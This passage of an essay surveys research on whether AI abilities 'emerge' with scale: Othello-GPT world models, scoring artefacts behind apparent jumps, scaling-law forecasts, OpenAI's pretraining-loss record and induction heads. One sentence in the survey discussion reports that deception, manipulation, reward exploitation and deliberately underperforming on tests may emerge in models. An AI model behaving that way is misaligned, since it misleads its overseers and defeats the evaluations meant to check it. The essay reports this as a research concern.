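Superconductivity, the flow of electricity without resistance in some very cold materials, took much longer to explain. According to Anderson, physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed 30 years before they explained it. They still had to find the right concepts to describe huge numbers of electrons acting together.

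AI developers are in a similar position. They know the arithmetic that each part of a network performs, but they lack ideas about the whole. Anderson's title, "More Is Different," gives less support to the view that size alone will produce superintelligence, since a larger tank of water behaves much like a smaller one. His argument gives a reason to expect surprises from large systems, but not a way to predict which systems will produce them or what they will be.

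### A stricter definition

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, complain that AI researchers have lost the useful part of Anderson's idea. On their account, a claim of emergence requires a new and simpler description of the system that still predicts what it does. Engineers can predict the flow of water from a few bulk quantities, such as its pressure, without following a single molecule. The simpler description "screens off" the details, meaning that someone who has the summary gains nothing from also knowing the details:

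P(what happens next | summary, details) ≈ P(what happens next | summary)

They list five conditions and hold that the word usually fits when at least some of them are met:

- Scaling: adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new organisation, which has a simple description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly into a new organisation, as water does when it freezes.
- Compression: the system itself uses a compressed representation of something, and works better for it.
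- Novel bases: the system finds a new set of building blocks, like an alphabet, for encoding regularities.
- Generalization: abilities that come from one task also solve different ones.

A sudden change is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that doesn't run until the programmer adds the last piece. Its performance then jumps, but nothing has emerged.

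Krakauer and colleagues contrast two sources of order. In physics and chemistry, complex structure comes from simple parts following simple rules, as when silicon and oxygen atoms form a quartz crystal, which they call "knowledge-out". Brains, economies and language models take in structure from a rich environment, which they call "knowledge-in". Training adjusts every weight of a language model individually, using a vast amount of human writing, so much of the finished model's order may have come from the text. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that good performance alone cannot establish emergence in a language model, and that researchers also have to examine how the model works internally.

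Krakauer and colleagues separate three things that AI researchers have meant by "emergence". The first is a sharp rise in some ability as models get larger. Wei and colleagues made this the standard meaning in 2022, but other researchers attribute the sharp rise partly to the choice of measurements. The second is an ability that nobody trained the model for. This is hard to establish because outsiders usually don't know what was in the training data, and a model may have learned arithmetic or legal reasoning from text that contained plenty of both. The third is that an AI has formed an internal model of the world that produced its data. Krakauer and colleagues find the evidence for this third meaning the most interesting, though still incomplete.

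### A test case: Othello-GPT

Their example is a small network that learned the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A square can change colour many times, so a list of the moves doesn't directly show which player holds each square.

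In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a sequence of squares, such as "C5, C6", and the task was to predict the next one. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board. Training reduced the share of its top choices that were illegal from 93 per cent to 0.01 per cent.

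Memorising games could not explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate in testing was still only 0.02 per cent. This generalisation is modest, because the task stayed the same and games with different openings can reach the same position.

They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. They used a probe, a small separate program that predicts something from the network's internal numbers, in this case whether each square is black, white or empty. Their best probe was wrong on 1.7 per cent of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong on about 26 per cent when they attached it to a network with random weights, which passes on some information about the moves without having learned anything.

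That probe had to be a small neural network itself, because simpler probes, which only add up weighted numbers, did badly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that this was because the Othello network encodes each square as "mine" or "yours" from the viewpoint of the player about to move. To turn "mine" into "black", a probe also has to take account of whose turn it is, and a weighted sum cannot combine the two facts correctly. When simple probes had to report "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, they were more than 99 per cent accurate from the fourth of the network's eight layers onwards, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

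A probe might succeed even if the network has not worked out the state of the board, because knowing who last played on each square is enough for a fair guess at who holds it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared the probes with a baseline that has this information but does not compute colour changes. The claim that the network represents the board held up best for "mine" and "yours".

The internal board matters mainly if the network uses it. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the network's internal numbers until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black, and then let the network continue. If its moves depend on the internal board, they should now be legal for the altered position. The moves generally shifted that way, and Nanda and colleagues later got the same kind of control just by adding a fixed set of numbers to the internal ones.

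Krakauer and colleagues nevertheless call the evidence for a causal role weak. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) interprets the same experiments as demonstrating one. This seems closer to the truth, because the edit was a simple addition, which is much less likely than a complicated edit to have changed many things besides the board.

Their other doubt is more serious. They cite a study that found that the internal board comes from a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb with no compact procedure behind them. For example, when a disc has just landed on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who has just moved. The rule doesn't carry over to other parts of the board, and later layers have to correct it when it is wrong, as it sometimes is.

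The network's design may explain why it works like this. A person following a game keeps one board in mind and updates it after every move. In this kind of network, the only information a layer can use from earlier moves is what the layers below it computed. If the board is complete only in the fifth layer, the early layers can't use it at the next move. The network has to reconstruct the position from the whole list of moves in only eight layers, and many small rules working in parallel are one way to do that.

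The two readings are compatible, since the probes concern what the network computes and the rules of thumb concern how it computes it. A short description, "it works out the position and then picks a legal move", predicts the network's choices almost perfectly without mentioning weights. That is a good case of emergence by the standard of Krakauer and colleagues. But the description doesn't predict the network's rare mistakes. Those probably depend on which rules misfire, so predicting them would require the details that the description is supposed to make unnecessary.

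Later work found the board even in networks with a single layer, but *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* reports that only deeper networks use it to choose moves. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on several versions of the rules at once, and simple probes could still find the board for each version.

Othello-GPT is an unusually easy case because the researchers knew the rules, so they knew which internal variables to look for. Nobody has a list of the internal variables a superintelligent system would need.

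### A label or an explanation

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, uses the word much more broadly. He holds that the abilities of deep neural networks are emergent because they belong to the whole network and nobody can deduce them from the behaviour of single neurons. He rejects definitions based on scale. If people had only built large models, he argues, they would never have seen a small model lack an ability, but the abilities would have the same causes.

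That argument is sound, but Havlík's positive case is weaker. He adopts Bedau's idea that some features of a system can be derived only by simulating it. In support, he cites the finding that changing a single initial weight by about one part in ten billion can affect the trained network as much as choosing all the initial weights afresh. This makes the final weights very hard to predict, but it doesn't show that the network's abilities are also hard to predict. Havlík himself reports that average performance improves quite regularly with size. Similarly, sensitivity to initial conditions makes weather forecasts fail after a couple of weeks, but we can still predict that January in Prague will be colder than July.

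Havlík's criterion is also very broad. Chalmers notes that file cabinets and decks of cards have properties that none of their parts have, so having such properties is not enough to make emergence interesting. Havlík also thinks that explaining a network's abilities through its internal mechanism is not a satisfactory goal, since nobody could deduce them from a description of every neuron. The work on Othello-GPT suggests he is too pessimistic, because it explains a good deal about how the network chooses a move by describing an internal board rather than every neuron.

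Yudkowsky objected to this way of using the word in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), long before large language models existed. He criticizes people who offer the noun as an explanation by itself, as in "intelligence is an emergent phenomenon". Almost everything larger than a quark arises from the interaction of smaller things, so the statement excludes almost nothing. People who accept it feel less curious but can make no new predictions. He suggests deleting "emergent" from such a sentence, or replacing it with "magical", and checking whether anyone would then expect anything different. He accepts the verb, since someone who says that chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms can point to a detailed physical model and let others judge it.

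*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* objects that the word "emergent" does carry information. Someone who calls consciousness emergent claims that it arises from the interaction of parts that aren't conscious, which a believer in souls would deny. Likewise, if an AI's ability is emergent, there is no point in searching its program for a line written to produce that ability.

*Is Emergence Magic?* criticizes Yudkowsky for attacking weak versions of the idea, and recalls an exchange in which a reader called superconductivity a perfect example of emergence. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that its absence is just as good an example. He was right that the word "emergence" doesn't explain why one metal superconducts and another doesn't. But it can still mark a useful research question, here which arrangement of the electrons makes the difference. Physicists answered it in 1957 with a theory in which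 electrons form pairs and all the pairs move together. The theory also explains how a metal can fail to superconduct. Heat breaks up the pairs, and the metal then has ordinary resistance.

To turn the label into a causal explanation of an AI ability, researchers would have to add the same kinds of information. They would need to identify the parts of the network that produce the ability, show by experiment that changing those parts changes the behaviour, and explain how training forms them. They would also need to know the required conditions, such as the amount of data or number of layers, well enough to predict when the ability would not appear. For Othello-GPT, they have much of the first two and only fragments of the rest. They have none of this for superintelligence, so the claim that it will emerge from larger networks is at most a guess about where to look.

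### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues also argue that no one has shown language models to have emergent intelligence, though they accept that the models may have emergent capabilities, some of which are likely to exceed human ones.

Krakauer and colleagues illustrate the difference with a calculator. It uses many efficient methods and does arithmetic far better than any person, but nobody calls it intelligent. It has no way to detect that two of its methods are alike or to adapt one to a new purpose. A gifted mathematician, who may be poor at arithmetic, does this constantly. Physicists did it with the inverse square law, a single idea that applies to gravity, electric charge and sound. Krakauer and colleagues define intelligence as solving many problems quickly and with little effort by using a few adaptable ideas, which they summarize as "less is more". They see language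 models as closer to a vast collection of calculators.

Krakauer and colleagues also discuss an experiment on learning. Monkeys and people can learn by trial and error which symbols go together in each of two hidden contexts, and a particular pattern of activity then forms in the hippocampus, a part of the brain. A person who is told the rule can form that pattern within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of emergence in a language model.

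A critic can answer that the calculator is a poor comparison because it performs a fixed set of operations, while a language model can immediately apply a new rule stated in its input, with no change to its weights. Whether the model's internal activity then reorganises as a hippocampus does is a narrower question. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also treats Othello-GPT as a network that tracks a changing state, which an ordinary calculator doesn't do.

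The mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026 strengthen this answer, since a collection of calculators is very unlikely to have found them. They are weaker evidence that the systems need little computation to find good ideas, because a system can reach a good idea through a search that uses a great deal of it.

Another problem is that Krakauer and colleagues compare people and machines at different levels. They quote researchers at the AI company Anthropic on the "massive complexity" behind even a simple response from a model, and contrast it with the simplicity of human ideas. But a human idea is simple only as people express it, and the activity of billions of nerve cells behind it is complex. A fair comparison would look at the ideas of both or the circuits of both.

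Even if they are right about present models, doing more with less is a doubtful test for superintelligence. The definitions by Good and by Genewein and colleagues depend on results. A machine that outperformed large groups of experts on virtually every task would meet both definitions, even if it used a power station's output and had no elegant ideas. It would also have the same effects on the world as a more efficient machine, apart from the electricity it used.

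A system that needed separate training for every kind of problem would fail on new kinds. Superintelligence therefore probably needs ideas that transfer from one problem to another, as Krakauer and colleagues say intelligence does. It has much less need to save energy, which brains evolved to do because food was scarce.

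## Whether new abilities appear suddenly and can be foreseen

If superintelligence came about as an emergent ability, as AI researchers now usually use the term, it would matter whether it appeared suddenly and whether anyone could foresee it. These are separate questions. Water freezes suddenly but at a known temperature, whereas a toddler's vocabulary grows gradually but no parent can predict which words it will contain in three months.

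### Jumps in early language models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend of the smaller models, so their definition covered both suddenness and unpredictability.

One example from Wei and colleagues is three-digit addition by OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which share a design but differ in size. The prompt gave each model a few solved sums and then a new one. The model with about 6 billion parameters answered roughly 1 per cent correctly, the one with 13 billion 8 per cent, and the one with 175 billion 80 per cent. A plot of only the models up to 6 billion parameters would have been nearly flat. Wei and colleagues found similar curves for unscrambling words, answering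 questions in Persian and sitting multiple-choice exams in dozens of subjects, though the rise came at different model sizes for different tasks.

The addition curve has few points. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so a steady climb across that gap would look the same as a jump.

Another of their cases shows how badly people can misjudge why scores stay flat as models grow. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that this was because the model reads text only from left to right. PaLM, a later Google model with 540 billion parameters, reads in the same direction but was trained with about eight times as much computation, and it beat guessing.

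### Sharp scores from gradual improvement

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that researchers create much of the suddenness by the way they score the tests. Suppose that an answer is 10 tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

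| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | about 3% |
| 0.90 | about 35% |
| 0.98 | about 82% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.90 to 0.98 adds more to the final score than raising it from 0.70 to 0.90, even though the increase is less than half as large. Most of the per-token improvement therefore happens before the final score rises much. Real errors are not independent, so actual curves follow this formula only loosely.

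They first tested the idea on existing models. They rescored GPT-3 models' answers to multiplication and addition problems by counting how many tokens someone would have to change, add or remove to correct each answer. Under this score, the models improved gradually with size. They also used larger sets of problems. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will usually get zero on a test of 100, which looks like a complete lack of the ability. With enough problems, the small models did better than chance.

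Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Jumps appeared under at most 5 of its 39 preferred scoring methods, and two methods accounted for over 92 per cent of the claimed cases. One gives credit only for an answer that exactly matches the correct one. The other, used for multiple-choice questions, gives credit only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. When the researchers scored Google's LaMDA models on some of the multiple-choice tests by how close their probabilities were to the correct answers, the jumps disappeared.

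Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks compressed small photographs and reconstructed them, with an average error that fell smoothly as the networks got larger. The researchers then counted a photograph as reconstructed only if its error was below a fixed limit. By that measure, the ability to reconstruct photographs appeared suddenly once networks passed a certain size. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by requiring a network to classify every character in a sequence correctly.

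These experiments show that a strict score can make a gradual improvement look like a jump, but not that every reported jump arose that way. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may have emergent abilities. The three-digit sums are a fair example of how much the scoring can explain. Scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent would correspond to about 22, 43 and 93 per cent per digit if each of the three digits had the same independent chance of being right. That rise is less abrupt but still steep.

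### Jumps that survive a gentler score

All-or-nothing scoring is appropriate for many purposes. An accountant needs every digit of a total to be correct, and one false step invalidates a proof. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps. A model that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time completes the proof about 5 per cent of the time. This rises to 37 per cent for a model that is 99 per cent accurate per step, and to about 90 per cent for one that is 99.9 per cent accurate. A mathematician using these three models would find that the first almost always fails and the third usually succeeds, and would be right to call that a new ability. In such cases, Schaeffer and colleagues have explained why the jump occurs more than they have shown that it isn't real.

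A smooth underlying curve is also less useful for forecasting than it sounds. Wei and colleagues had already found that on several tasks, models gave steadily more probability to the correct answers while their scores stayed at chance. Progress could therefore be measured in advance, but the smooth curve didn't show at what model size the scores would rise sharply.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their loss rather than their size. They trained more than 30 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions at many points during training. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whether they were small with more training or large with less. On four of the question sets, covering exam subjects and school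 mathematics, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The change still appeared at that point when they used the smoother scores that Schaeffer and colleagues recommend for multiple-choice questions.

This is evidence that some thresholds are more than an effect of scoring, and it suggests that size matters mainly because it lowers the loss. But the value of 2.2 depends on their text and how they split it into tokens, so it can't be applied to another developer's models. They also found it by looking at where the scores rose.

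A model's average loss can decline smoothly even when its loss on individual tokens changes suddenly, as long as there are many small jumps and they happen at different times. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen tracked the loss on a million individual tokens through five training runs. The loss on a single token often rose or fell abruptly, and these changes were surprisingly consistent across runs.

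In other experiments, which runs make the jump depends on chance. For *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many copies of small networks on tasks such as adding numbers longer than any in the training examples. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. On some tasks, most copies either nearly always failed or nearly always succeeded. As the networks got larger, the share of successful copies rose gradually.

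A developer who trains only one model of each size never sees those shares. If 10, 40 and 80 per cent of runs succeed at three successive sizes, the developer has about a 43 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8) of seeing two failures and then a success, and would then report a jump at the third size. Another developer using different random seeds might report it at the second. Frontier models cost too much to train many times, so if their abilities depend heavily on luck, the best possible forecast for a single model would be a probability. Zhao and colleagues found similar variation in exam scores among small language models, but it is unclear how much of it remains in frontier models.

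Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) raised a different doubt in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* They asked whether supposedly emergent abilities may just be in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples or instructions in the input, with no change to its weights. They ran more than 1,000 experiments, on models of up to 175 billion parameters, comparing performance with and without such help. When models were given no examples and had not been trained to follow instructions, nearly all the supposedly emergent abilities disappeared. The exceptions were a test of grammar with invented words, which they attributed to skill with language, and a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which they attributed to memory. They concluded that the models had acquired a general ability to use what is in the input, but no separate ability to reason.

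This finding usefully corrects the long lists of emergent abilities that people compiled in 2022 and 2023. But in-context learning is itself an ability that smaller models largely lacked and nobody programmed, so how it arose still needs explaining. The finding also concerns models that predate large-scale reinforcement learning. When a 2026 model solves an open problem in mathematics, its input contains no solved example of that problem.

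### Forecasts from smaller models

Developers can forecast one property of a large model quite well, which is its loss. They train a series of small models, fit a formula, and extend it. A simple formula of this kind, known as a scaling law, is

loss ≈ E + A × C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation in training, E is a floor that no model can get below, and A and α come from the fit. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found an α of about 0.05 for well-chosen combinations of model size and data. At that value, ten times as much computation cuts the part of the loss above the floor by about 11 per cent.

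OpenAI used the method for GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted how well GPT-4 would write short programs that pass automatic tests, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. To get a smooth trend, it used the average logarithm of the share of attempts that passed, much the same remedy that Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that year.

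OpenAI's forecast excluded the 15 hardest problems and grouped the rest by how well small models did on them. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The method works when small models succeed often enough to have a measurable success rate, so it is least useful for predicting abilities they lack entirely.

Trends can also reverse. The same report describes a task in which a model has to judge whether a bet on a chance event was wise, given the odds. Performance had fallen as models got larger, because the larger models judged the bet by how it turned out, but GPT-4 got every question right.

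In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues looked for a way to forecast an ability before any model shows it. Finetuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. They found that finetuned models rise above chance at a smaller size than models without finetuning, and that more examples lower this size further. They therefore finetuned small models on varying amounts of data, fitted a curve to the size at which models first rose above chance with each amount, and extended the curve towards almost no extra data. The extended curve predicts how large a model must be to manage the task without finetuning.

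On four standard tests where the larger models' results were already known, this method sometimes predicted accurately whether models with up to four times as much training computation would succeed. Four times is a small step, since the two largest GPT-3 models differ by more than a factor of 13 in size alone. The method also needs a test of the ability and examples to train on, so researchers could use it to estimate when models will pass a particular exam, but not to foresee an ability that nobody has thought to test.

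Even results on an apparently simple test can be hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined multiple-choice questions in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a model's probability for the right option rises smoothly from 0.20 to 0.35 as the model grows. The larger model will pick that option if the most probable wrong option has a probability of 0.30, but not if it has 0.40. A forecaster must therefore also predict the probability of each wrong option, and those probabilities follow model size much less closely than the loss does.

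*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: A Survey* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) found that researchers still did not agree on a definition of emergent abilities. Some require a sudden rise in performance, some require unpredictability, and others require only that larger models have an ability smaller ones lack. Berti and colleagues also include deception, manipulation and exploiting flaws in a reward among the behaviours that may emerge. Testing for these is even harder, because a model that is good at deception may deliberately do badly.

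### OpenAI's loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is the most informative record of loss and abilities at the frontier. It reports the loss, which Pachocki calls log-perplexity, of 13 models on OpenAI's own code. The models date from GPT-3.5 onwards and were measured before any post-training.

He matches losses to abilities, starting with GPT-3.5, which could converse fluently at a loss of about 0.99. At about 0.91, GPT-4 could make good use of written-out reasoning, which led OpenAI to train later models specifically to reason. What he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. The history begins earlier, with GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3, which could learn from examples in its input. OpenAI left both off the chart because, given what they had trained on, their skill at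 predicting code is a poor measure of their general ability.

The mathematical case is the most specific. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year to evaluate them. When it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model began solving them one after another. Because the problems were in use before the change, this is better evidence of a real jump than a test chosen afterwards. Schaeffer's point about scoring still applies, because a proof is scored as either correct or not, and the earlier models may have been getting closer all along.

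Pachocki admits that these thresholds were not clear beforehand. Yudkowsky, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, puts it more forcefully, saying that nobody on Earth had predicted where each ability would fall on the chart. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss in advance, but could not tell which abilities the model would have until it existed.

The forecast for the next stage has the same limitation. Pachocki does not know which transformative abilities will come at 0.68 to 0.70, and adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. In natural logarithms, that range corresponds to a typical probability of about 50 per cent for the right token, slightly above the 47 per cent at 0.76. Because the forecast does not name the abilities, it is hard to refute, and almost any impressive result in that range would seem to confirm it. It also extrapolates from four or five past cases, with no theory of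 why 0.70 should matter more than 0.72.

Equal drops in loss also do not mean equal gains in ability. An unknown part of the remaining 0.76 comes from arbitrary choices in the code, such as the names a programmer picks, and no model can remove it. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach this floor, while each small drop corresponds to a larger gain in intelligence. If he is right, a forecaster who extrapolates from past gains in ability per unit of loss will underestimate future gains.

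### The faster fall in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the same figures. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an even stronger internal model that appears on OpenAI's chart. Thirteen points are too few to determine the ratio very precisely, and according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts it between about four and ten, depending on the method used to fit the trend.

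Scaling laws suggest the opposite. Each further reduction in loss needs a larger multiple of computation than the one before, so if computation grows at a steady rate, the loss should fall more and more slowly. Something else must have changed, such as the quality of the algorithms or the rate at which OpenAI added computation.

OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to automation, though AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the online forum LessWrong, offers a similar but less dramatic explanation. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power that had become available in the meantime. The timing fits, because OpenAI's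 president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the explanation that any alternative must improve on.

Forecasts depend heavily on which explanation is right. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the newer rate, but nearly three years at the older one. If the steep stretch came from clearing a backlog, the pace should drop once the backlog is gone, whereas lasting improvements in how research is done could sustain it. Neither explanation helps predict what a model at 0.70 could do.

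Anthropic's figures only partly support the idea of a general acceleration. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve in December 2026. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic's had kept declining while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

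### How far loss tracks ability

One objection to the measurements in OpenAI's record is that the company changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose a model's total penalty on a file is 910 and the tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens, so the loss per token is 0.91. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has a loss of about 0.96.

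An uncorrected change of this kind would hide some of the progress after GPT-4, so the older trend would look flatter than it was and METR's ratio would be too high. The change would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again, with the opposite effect. Developers could avoid the problem by dividing the total penalty by the size of the file in bytes, which is the same for every tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested this when he published a loss of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test set. Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so this loss is directly comparable to OpenAI's figures, and it is close to the one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

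According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also admits that the held-out dataset is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out. The data's narrowness may be as much of a concern as its size. If newer models happened to train on more code that resembles OpenAI's, their loss on this set would fall faster than their loss on text in general.

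The objection that matters most for foresight is about what the loss leaves out. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, though almost three years and a very large difference in ability separate them. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Kaplan's post gives numbers for several models, which IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports. The ability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests:

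| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss of the four models, but o3 and o1 both score higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Higher scores don't correspond to lower loss among Anthropic's models either. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses, but their scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140.

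These figures do not conflict with the thresholds that Du and colleagues found. Their models all had the same kind of training, without reinforcement learning, so they differed mainly in loss. Finished products differ in at least loss and reinforcement learning, and a threshold in loss may move when the reinforcement learning changes. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still regards loss as an excellent research tool, for instance for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

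METR's researchers have noticed a related mismatch. Techkoll reports that two broad measures of ability, the Epoch index and one of METR's own, show no break in early 2026 like the one in OpenAI's loss. The researchers suggest in a preliminary note that models also differ in how well they use a long output, for example to reason in many steps, and that OpenAI's models improved at this while their loss hardly changed. This hypothesis would explain why ability kept rising during the flat years and why it did not rise much faster when loss fell steeply.

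All this complicates the account of mathematics at a loss of 0.76. Mowshowitz points out that lower loss and better mathematics may have arrived together only because everything was improving. But GPT-5.2, with a loss close to GPT-4's, had already benefited from years of work on reasoning, and the run of major results came only after the loss had fallen much further. This suggests that post-training alone, as it stood then, was not enough. A cleaner test would be to apply the newest post-training to an old pretrained model and count how many of the same problems it solved.

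Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, a decisive ability could appear with no warning in the loss. They also describe a model that never outputs the letter "Z". Its loss is infinite on any text containing a "Z", because it gives that letter zero probability, yet it could be extremely capable. A loss of 0.70 therefore cannot guarantee or rule out an ability in the way that a k above or below 1 determines whether a chain reaction sustains itself. Any loss threshold is a pattern among models trained in similar ways, and it may fail when developers change the training method.

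## How a new ability forms inside a neural network

Researchers have worked out how a few simple abilities form during training, mostly in networks far smaller than the leading ones. They have also proposed general models of why some abilities appear suddenly. Nobody has explained the loss thresholds in OpenAI's record.

### Induction heads

Current language models are transformers, a type of network whose layers contain attention heads. For each token in the input, an attention head compares the token's internal numbers with those of earlier tokens and copies information from the best matches.

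*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers work together to continue a pattern. An example input is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", with each word treated as one token.

1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the position just after it. The position of "sat" now carries the information that "cat" came before it.
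2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer searches for a position that carries this information, and finds "sat". This is the induction head.
3. The induction head copies "sat" forward and raises its probability as the next token.

Whenever B followed A earlier in the text, the heads make B more likely after the next A, whatever words A and B are. They do this even for a string of random tokens that occurs twice, which is how Olsson and colleagues identify them. The later head depends on the earlier head's output, so a standard transformer needs at least two layers to do this.

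Continuing a pattern is a simple kind of in-context learning, and Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads may be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. At first the difference was below 0.15. In models with more than one layer, it rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the typical probability a model gives the right token is about one and a half times as high at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models never formed them and never became much good at in-context learning.

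The models also became worse at some predictions. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions for the opening of a Harry Potter novel before and after the change. The models got much better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head should cause this mistake, so the explanation covers failures as well as successes, as Craver's standard requires.

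Two experiments provide evidence beyond the timing. In one, Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a head could match directly on the previous token, which made the early head unnecessary. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. In the other, they removed heads from small trained models and found that, in models with only attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads.

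"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no results from removing heads in its full-scale models, and few training snapshots of large models. In large models, induction heads and in-context learning might appear together because both depend on something else, such as a general ability to pass results from one layer to the next. Researchers therefore have an account of how in-context learning actually works in small models, but can only plausibly extend it to large ones. This gap matters because Lu and colleagues attributed most of the supposedly emergent abilities of earlier models to in-context learning.

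Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, came closer to explaining the timing. They studied a modified transformer on a minimal task and proved that training can change its weights in only 19 independent directions. In their experiments, three of these directions accounted for the formation of an induction head. The time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples that time. This result predicts when an ability will appear, though in a network simple enough to analyse on paper.

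### Grokking

Sometimes a network seems to have finished learning, then improves suddenly much later. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reports this in transformers with about 400,000 parameters. Each network had to fill in the table of an operation such as division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96 as hours do after 12. The numbers were shown as arbitrary symbols that gave no information about size or order, so the network had to find the structure from the equations alone.

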